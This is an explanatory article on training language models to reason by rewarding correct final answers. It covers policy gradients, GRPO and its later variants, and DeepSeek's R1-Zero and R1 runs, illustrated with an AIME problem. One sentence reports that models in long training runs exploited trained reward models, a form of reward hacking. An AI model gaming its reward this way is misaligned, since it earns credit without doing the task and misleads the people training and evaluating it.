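# Training reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, and how this differs from imitating human text

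## What are the two kinds of training being compared?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Its developers train it in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate existing text, mostly written by people, such as web pages, books and worked solutions. In the second, the model writes its own solutions to problems with known answers, and training makes the solutions that reached the correct answer more probable. This stage is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

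A problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) shows the difference. The AIME is a competition for strong high-school students in the United States, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The problem concerns two real numbers $x$ and $y$, both greater than 1, for which

$$\log_x(y^x) = \log_y(x^{4y}) = 10,$$

and the task is to find $xy$.

Art of Problem Solving's wiki page *2024 AIME I Problems/Problem 2* has a short solution by a contributor called Technodoggo. It uses the rules of logarithms to rewrite the condition as two equations, $x\log_x y = 10$ and $4y\log_y x = 10$. Multiplying them gives $4xy(\log_x y \cdot \log_y x) = 100$. The product in the brackets always equals 1, so $4xy = 100$ and $xy = 25$.

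Imitation training would use those lines as the target. Each adjustment makes the model a little more likely to reproduce what Technodoggo wrote, word for word, when given the problem. The reinforcement learning stage uses only the problem and the number 25 from the page. The model writes its own attempt, a program compares the final answer with 25, and the attempt earns a reward if the two match.

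The model's attempt doesn't have to resemble Technodoggo's solution. A different solution on RandomMath, another site that hosts competition solutions, rewrites the condition as $x^{10} = y^x$ and $y^{10} = x^{4y}$, raises the second equation to the power $x$, and substitutes the first. Equating exponents again gives $4xy = 100$. Training on Technodoggo's text makes this second solution less likely at the point where the two diverge, while a check on the final answer scores both the same.

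### Imitating text, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, numbers, or symbols such as an equals sign. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "4xy = 100, so xy =" a good model might give "25" a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among all the other tokens. To produce text, the software that runs the model draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

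The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $q$ is the problem, $s$ a solution of $n$ tokens and $\pi$ the model, then

$$\pi(s \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(s_t \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to every token of a hundred-token solution will reproduce that solution exactly about once in 38,000 tries. The same model may still get the answer right most of the time, because many other texts also end in 25. The probability of answering correctly is therefore quite different from the probability of writing one particular person's solution, even though the same token probabilities determine both.

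Pretraining, by far the larger part of imitation training, applies this method to an enormous body of text. The training program takes a passage and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each token that came next more probable. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, note that every token counts equally, whatever the quality of the page. A wrong solution on a forum therefore gets as much weight in training as a correct one of the same length.

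The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the model behind its reasoning system R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It used plain web pages and e-books, which included a substantial amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also found that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the "human text" a recent model imitates is mostly, but not entirely, written by humans.

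Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given only the AIME problem, the model may write a solution or go on to Problem 3, since either could follow on a web page.

### What a base model can already do

A language model can perform much better with the right prompt, without any further training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight questions with worked answers before the question they wanted a model to solve. One question was about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought, or chain for short.

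On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, chains of thought more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models Wei and colleagues tried. The researchers also ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation without any reasoning. In the other, it gave its answer before its reasoning. Neither did noticeably better than ordinary prompting, so both the content of the steps and their place before the answer appear to matter. Only large models benefited, however. Models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains, and sometimes scored worse than they did without them.

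Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised scores on arithmetic and logic tasks, even without worked examples. A large model can therefore write useful steps before anyone has rewarded it for doing so, but it does so unreliably. DeepSeek's base model averaged 15.6% on the 2024 AIME when its reinforcement learning began.

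Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It trains the model in the same way as pretraining, but on a much smaller, selected set of prompts with good answers. This turns a model that continues documents into one that responds to requests. An SFT set for mathematics could well contain the AIME problem paired with Technodoggo's solution.

SFT requires people to write the answers, and good worked reasoning takes much longer to write than a final number. Guo and colleagues also argue that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from seeing. Technodoggo's solution, for example, contains no false starts and doesn't test the result on actual values (roughly $x = 1.535$ and $y = 16.291$, according to RandomMath). It presents only the finished argument, which suits a competition wiki but perhaps doesn't give a learner enough.

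### Scoring the model's own attempts

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. A sampled chain is one complete attempt that the policy generates by drawing tokens in turn. A verifier is a program that decides whether the final answer is correct by matching it to a known answer, running tests or checking a formal proof. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores the individual steps of the chain. When a verifier supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

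Suppose the policy writes four chains for the AIME problem. One multiplies the equations and another works with exponents; both reach 25 and get the reward. The third follows Technodoggo's solution but drops the factor of 4, so it reaches 100 and gets nothing. The fourth makes two mistakes that cancel, so it reaches 25 and gets the same reward as the first two. Unlike an outcome reward, a process reward could give the third chain credit for its correct steps and score the fourth lower for its mistakes.

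Both kinds of misjudgement occur in practice, though not equally often. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which a Google model had reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and found that two had done so by coincidence. Among 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, with a calculation error or a single missing step. In this small sample, a right answer was decent evidence of right reasoning, while a wrong answer was a less reliable guide to the reasoning behind it.

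Competition mathematics suits the method because answers are easy to check. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 high-school competition problems whose final answers, once put into a standard form, a program can compare by exact match. The program first has to find the answer in the model's output. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, noticed that models often ignored the format they had been given. Their checker therefore looks for the answer in three ways, and moving from one way to three sometimes raised a model's measured score by up to 10 points, even though its mathematics had not improved. Programming solutions can be checked with a set of test cases, and formal proofs with a proof checker.

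RLVR also depends on the imitation that came before it, because the starting model must already succeed now and then. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's paper, explained why in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. If the model makes 15 guesses at a problem and all 15 are wrong, every guess gets zero reward and the training has no signal. A base model that scores 15.6% on the AIME is weak, but it produces some correct answers to reward. Guo and colleagues similarly credit pretraining on mathematics and code with giving the model the ability to generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can then select.

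Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an older way of using reinforcement learning on language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as keeping the rest of this set-up but replacing the second model with a verification function. A preference is a matter of judgement that a learned model can only approximate, whereas an answer such as $xy = 25$ is either correct or incorrect.

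### From a prompt to a standard method

Most of the components existed by mid-2022. Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting that January, and Kojima's one-sentence version followed in May. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, appeared between the two. It was an early method that fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning chains when they led to correct answers. It ran into the problem Kambhampati describes, as GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not begin improving this way even on arithmetic.

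The approach became widely known on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of its model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, scored 12% according to the text of the announcement and 9.3% according to its table. OpenAI said that accuracy kept improving both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. It published little other explicit information about the training, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted a week later.

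*Tülu 3* introduced the name RLVR that November. Lambert and colleagues presented the method as a simplification of earlier work and acknowledged that others had already used it for mathematics alone. They applied it last, after SFT and a round of training on preferences, using roughly 30,000 prompts. About half came from GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were instructions that a program could check. The gains were modest, given how widely the method was later adopted. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve.

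In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and a paper describing how it trained the model, which gave other researchers a method they could examine and try to repeat. In one experiment, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied RLVR directly to the base model. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September.

By July 2026 the method had become routine. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes reasoning models as "a standard part of modern model releases". He uses "reasoning" to mean only that a model writes out intermediate steps, not that it reasons as people do. Developers have since moved on to controlling how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released the week before Raschka wrote, has three sizes, each with roughly five or six settings for reasoning effort.

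## How does one correct answer change the model?

One correct answer changes a reasoning model only slightly. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that skipped SFT, with 10,400 updates of 512 chains each, so about 5.3 million chains shaped the final model. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each chain against others that the model wrote for the same problem.

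### One training step

Each training step starts with a random draw of problems from the training set. For R1-Zero, each step used 32 problems, and the model wrote 16 chains of thought for each one. The 16 chains for one problem form a group. A chain could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit that DeepSeek later doubled.

The verifier then has to find the final answer in each chain and check it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could read them. Verifiers differ in how much of the work they check. Matching a number checks only the last line of a chain, and a test suite checks a program only on the inputs somebody chose. A proof checker examines every step of a formal proof, so two mistakes can't cancel out and leave a correct answer, as they can in an AIME solution.

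Even matching answers is awkward when the same quantity can be written in several ways. For *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University therefore converted problems to have whole-number answers. If an answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a+b+c$. This produced 17,000 problems, though a wrong expression can occasionally have the right sum.

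The verifier's result becomes a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning between the required tags. GRPO accepts any numerical score, and in *DeepSeekMath* the scores came from a trained reward model. DeepSeek used fixed rules for R1-Zero because it had found trained reward models easy to exploit in long training runs. Fixed rules can also fail, for more ordinary reasons. If all rewards are zero, Verma (2026), in the practitioner's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises checking the format reward, the program that extracts the answers, and the spread of rewards within each group.

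Finally, the software converts each chain's reward into an advantage, which measures how far the chain scored above or below the average for its problem. The update raises the probability of the tokens in chains with positive advantages and lowers it for those in chains with negative advantages. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a change made for one problem also affects the others.

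### Where the update comes from

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward on a problem $q$ is simply the probability that the model answers it correctly:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{o} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(o).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $o$ runs over all possible chains, and $R(o)$ is the reward for a chain. Training should move the parameters in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is its gradient, $\nabla J$. The reward of a given chain doesn't depend on the parameters, only its probability does, so

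$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{o} R(o)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(o \mid q).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible chains is astronomically large. A rule from calculus, the log-derivative identity, turns it into something that sampling can estimate. The derivative of $\log f$ is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{o} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big].$$

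The right-hand side is an average over chains the model itself writes, so the software can estimate it by sampling some chains, computing $R(o)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ for each, and taking the mean. This formula is the policy gradient. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives it in the same way for language models. The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so a verifier can be any program that returns a number, including a compiler or a comparison of two strings.

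The probability of a chain is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

where $o_{<t}$ means the tokens before $o_t$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, explains each term as the direction in which the parameters must move to make that token more likely. The reward says how far to move. With rewards of 1 and 0, the update raises the probability of every token in every correct chain, and wrong chains lose probability only because the total has to remain 1.

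### Why the group average comes off

The estimate becomes less noisy if the software subtracts a number $b$, called a baseline, from every reward. The subtraction doesn't change the expected direction, because the extra term is $b$ times

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = \sum_o \nabla \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \nabla \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

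The probabilities of all chains add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so no update can raise all of them at once. Adding the same amount to every reward therefore does not change the average update.

Subtracting the average reward from each reward reduces noise in a small sample. Most tokens in a long chain have little to do with whether the answer is right. One chain may say "so" where another says "thus", and rewarding a correct chain makes its accidental wording more likely too. These accidental changes cancel out over many chains but not over 16. If the wording is unrelated to correctness, the variance it adds is proportional to the average squared multiplier on each chain's update. For a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, subtracting 0.9 from each reward reduces this average from 0.9 to 0.09. For a problem that it solves 10% of the time, subtracting 0.1 only reduces it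 from 0.1 to 0.09.

GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline. That average includes the chain's own reward, whereas the proof above assumes that $b$ doesn't depend on the chain. Liu and colleagues show that this affects only the size of the update. In a group of $G$ chains, the difference between a chain's reward and the group average is $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between its reward and the average of the others. With eight chains, the update is 7/8 as large as it would otherwise be, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for that.

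### Eight chains, worked through

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, a measure of how spread out they are. The advantage of chain $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the chain's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes eight chains for the AIME problem and two of them reach 25. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct chain gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong chain gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$.

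| Correct chains out of 8 | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A correct answer therefore has the strongest effect when it is rare. When seven chains succeed and one fails, the update comes mostly from the failure. The ByteDance team gave −1 rather than 0 for a wrong answer, which produces the same advantages because the formula removes any difference in scale.

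Kambhampati's case of 15 wrong guesses corresponds to the first row, where every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero in the last row, so a problem that the model always solves is useless for training too, and the choice of difficulty matters. If each chain succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ chains contains both right and wrong answers with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For eight chains, this is 99% when $p$ is one half, but only 8% when $p$ is 1% or 99%. Bigger groups help with hard problems. With 64 chains, the number that DeepSeek used in *DeepSeekMath*, a problem with a 1% success rate gives a usable group 47% of the time, but the model has to generate eight times as much text. Before training, Liu and colleagues gave several base models eight attempts at MATH problems. Every model solved enough of them at least once to make training worthwhile.

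As the model improves, problems that were once suitable become too easy. The ByteDance team saw the share of problems with all 16 chains correct keep rising during training, so fewer problems in each batch contributed anything. Their remedy, dynamic sampling, discards groups whose chains are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups that contain both.

### The full objective

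GRPO gives each token $t$ of chain $i$ a score,

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

It averages these scores over the $n_i$ tokens of each chain, then over the $G$ chains of the group, and maximises the expected result:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\Big],$$

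$$\text{where}\quad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}.$$

The probability ratio $\rho$ compares a token's probability under the current parameters with its probability under the parameters that generated the chain. The two can differ because generating text is slow, so developers want several updates from each batch. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 chains at a time and split them among 16 updates, so the model had already changed 15 times before the last update. At the first update, every ratio is 1 and its gradient is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. The first GRPO update on each batch therefore matches the policy gradient derived above, except that GRPO divides by length and standard deviation and includes a KL penalty.

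Clipping limits how far the later updates can move token probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it as part of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token in a correct chain is more than 1.2 times as probable as it was, the clipped term stops growing and the token gets no further push from that batch. For a token in a wrong chain, the push stops once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value. The minimum in the formula ensures that clipping doesn't block corrections to tokens that have moved the wrong way. If a token in a correct chain has fallen to half its old probability, the unclipped term is smaller, so the update still pushes the token back up.

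The same percentage limit holds back unlikely tokens much more than likely ones, which can reduce variety. The ByteDance team give the example of a 20% limit, under which a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach. In the team's early runs, the chains in some groups became almost identical. The team raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.8, which preserved more variety. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a much looser limit, in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. This lets a token's probability rise to as much as 11 times its old value within a batch before clipping. It doesn't limit decreases, because the lower limit on the ratio becomes -9 and the ratio can't be negative. DeepSeek reported that lower values of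 $\varepsilon$ cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

The last term is a penalty on the KL divergence between the current model and a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. DeepSeek estimates it for each token as $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current model. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the reference gave a token 0.25 and the current model gives it 0.5, the estimate is $0.5 + 0.69 - 1 = 0.19$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, for which DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

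The ByteDance team dropped the penalty, as did Liu and colleagues. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the learned reward model scores accurately. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier doesn't need this protection, because it can compare a final answer with 25 equally well however strange the chain before it is. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference copy needs.

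### The same credit for every token

Every token in a chain gets the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. Suppose the model drops the factor of 4 in one chain for the AIME problem, gets 100, tests this on actual numbers, finds the mistake and ends with the correct answer, 25. In a group with two correct chains, each token in this chain gets +1.73, including the ones that dropped the factor. If the model sets up both equations correctly in another chain but gets the answer wrong because of a slip in the last line, all of that chain's tokens get −0.58.

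Every token in a chain gets the same credit because the policy gradient credits each token with the reward that comes after it, and an outcome reward comes only at the end. Training relies on averages to distinguish the tokens that helped. If we ignore the division by length, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so an opening that all eight chains share gets no net push. A slip that occurs in one correct chain and five wrong ones gets a total advantage of about −1.2 and becomes less likely. But a slip that the model nearly always repairs has little connection with the outcome, so training doesn't consistently make it less likely.

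PPO can tell these tokens apart because it trains an additional model, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction just before token $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward given at that token, PPO calculates

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1, control how much later rewards and predictions count. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of a token before the end is the change in predicted success. For the chain with the repaired mistake, a good value model might predict a 0.6 chance of success before the mistake, 0.2 after it and 0.7 after the repair. The mistake then gets an advantage of −0.4 and the repair +0.5. With both settings at 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction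 made just before that token, which is much closer to what GRPO does.

The value model takes a lot of computing resources because it is usually another large language model trained alongside the policy, as Lambert notes. Its predictions also have to be good. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIPO* that several successful PPO systems prepared their value models using models already fine-tuned on long chains of thought. Some of these systems' improvement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from PPO's finer assignment of credit.

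Process rewards are another way to separate good steps from bad ones. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek tried a version of GRPO in which a trained model scored every step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. This version beat the outcome-only one in tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But it needs a learned scorer, and DeepSeek ruled those out for R1-Zero's training, whether they scored steps or final answers.

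### What later versions changed

Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's two divisions distort the objective. Dividing by a chain's length spreads its advantage over all its tokens, so each token in a wrong chain of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong chain of 1,000. This favours longer chains among wrong answers and shorter ones among correct answers, where each token of a shorter chain gets a larger boost.

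This bias matters because many researchers had taken the growth of chains during training as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, called the result Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), and compared it with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Chains grew in both runs at first, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the reward began to level off. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found supporting evidence with a related fine-tuning method, which produced longer outputs when it trained on both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. It is less clear how much the bias contributed to R1-Zero's long chains, because the GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length. Liu and colleagues found division by length in all five open-source PPO programs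 they examined, even though PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. Liu and colleagues object that it gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, whose rewards vary little. In the table above, the absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 for a problem with one correct chain and 8 for a problem with four. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the totals are 1.75 and 4. The harder problem therefore counts for 66% as much as the balanced one under GRPO, instead of 44%. In general, the total is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the standard deviation to compare the methods. Whether the extra weight is harmful probably depends on the aim, since someone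 who wants a model to make progress on its hardest problems might choose it deliberately.

The ByteDance team started from a practical failure. Their plain GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. They then added one change after another:

| Version | 2024 AIME score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
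| Ignore chains that the length limit cut off | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise chains gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| Weight all tokens in a group equally | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% |

To fix the length problem, the team divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of the length of each chain, so a token in a long, rambling chain counts as much as any other. Cut-off chains had been a problem because they never reached an answer and so counted as failures, even when the reasoning up to that point was sound. Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but the team added the changes in only one order, and the gain from each might have been different in another order.

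These revisions still give every token in a chain the same advantage. Ma, Yang and colleagues, who worked with Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tried to change this without going back to a value model. Their algorithm, FIPO, multiplies each token's advantage by a weight

$$f_t = \text{clip}\left(\exp\Big(\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \Delta\log p_k\Big),\ 1,\ 1.2\right),$$

where $\Delta \log p_k$ is the change in the log-probability of token $k$ since the model wrote the chain. The factor $\gamma$ here makes the influence of later tokens halve every 32 tokens. If recent updates have made the text from a token onwards more probable, the token's advantage grows by up to 20%. Otherwise it stays as it was. The algorithm also leaves out tokens whose probabilities have jumped too far, because an early version without this safeguard collapsed after about 70 steps.

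The weight depends only on how the model's own probabilities are changing, not on whether a step is correct. A mistake that the model later repairs can still get extra credit if training is reinforcing the text around it. With the same base model and problems as the ByteDance team, FIPO raised the average score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 56%, and on the 2025 AIME from 38% to 43%. The average reasoning chain also grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the longer reasoning, but weighting and length changed together, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better credit from the benefit of longer reasoning. They tested FIPO only on mathematics.

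## What happened when this training was run on large models?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run raised the average score of its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The first version, from January 2025, gave the final score as 71.0%. The base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

### The R1-Zero run

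The run lasted 10,400 steps, with no SFT beforehand and rewards only for correctness and format. Each problem came with a short instruction to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another, with no advice on how to reason. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no easy way to check them.

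The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the model went from solving about 5 on average to about 23. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Accuracy improved most on hard problems. On MATH, it rose from about 55% to 90% at the highest of the five difficulty levels, while the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there. But on IF-Eval, a test of following formatting instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, below the base model's 58.6%.

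The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no part of the reward depended on length. DeepSeek attributes this growth solely to the model's own adaptation. But the sharpest rise in length came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy also jumped then. The old limit had probably been cutting off long attempts at the hardest problems, which then counted as failures.

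### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x, \quad a > 1.$$

The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and reached a fourth-degree equation, $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", returned to the original equation and again began by squaring both sides.

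DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was developing its own problem-solving strategies, and counted words to see how widespread the change was. Three experts chose ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. This increase is weaker evidence of reflection than it seems, because the list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument, and because longer chains contain more of most words.

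The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The length limit increased at around the same time as the spikes, so the extra room may explain some of them.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. The scores below are percentages. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's.

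| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

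The 59.0% score comes from the base model fine-tuned on a few thousand edited chains from R1-Zero, so the fall doesn't mean that SFT damaged R1-Zero itself. DeepSeek kept chains with correct answers and a readable format, and had human annotators and another model rewrite them in a conversational style. It attributes the gap to R1-Zero to the small size of this set.

Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language, then recovered most of the lost performance. Next, DeepSeek used rejection sampling: it sampled many chains and kept only the correct ones for the model to imitate. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. It fine-tuned the base model on the whole set and finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, using rewards based on human preferences only in the last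 400.

The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points but the AIME score by only 1.7 points, or about half a problem. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, 78.8% against 88.1%. It seems that the additional stages mainly made the model's answers easier to read and more useful for general requests, and that R1-Zero already had most of the mathematical ability.

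DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each Nvidia H800 GPU. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours, making the SFT data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. The total excludes the base model and the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with other GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training of DeepSeek-V3, which would cost about $5.6 million at the same price.

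### What the base model had already seen

DeepSeek qualifies its claim that reasoning emerged from reinforcement learning. It concedes that the base model had already seen much reasoning text and may have learned from OpenAI answers in its pretraining data, though DeepSeek says it didn't include these on purpose. It also warns against taking R1's vivid first-person reasoning as a sign of human-like intelligence, since this style mainly reflects choices DeepSeek made when preparing the supervised fine-tuning examples.

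To test how much the OpenAI text mattered, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data can't have included o1's output. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. A large improvement therefore doesn't require imitating o1. Human solutions or the output of older models may still have helped, and 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's score.

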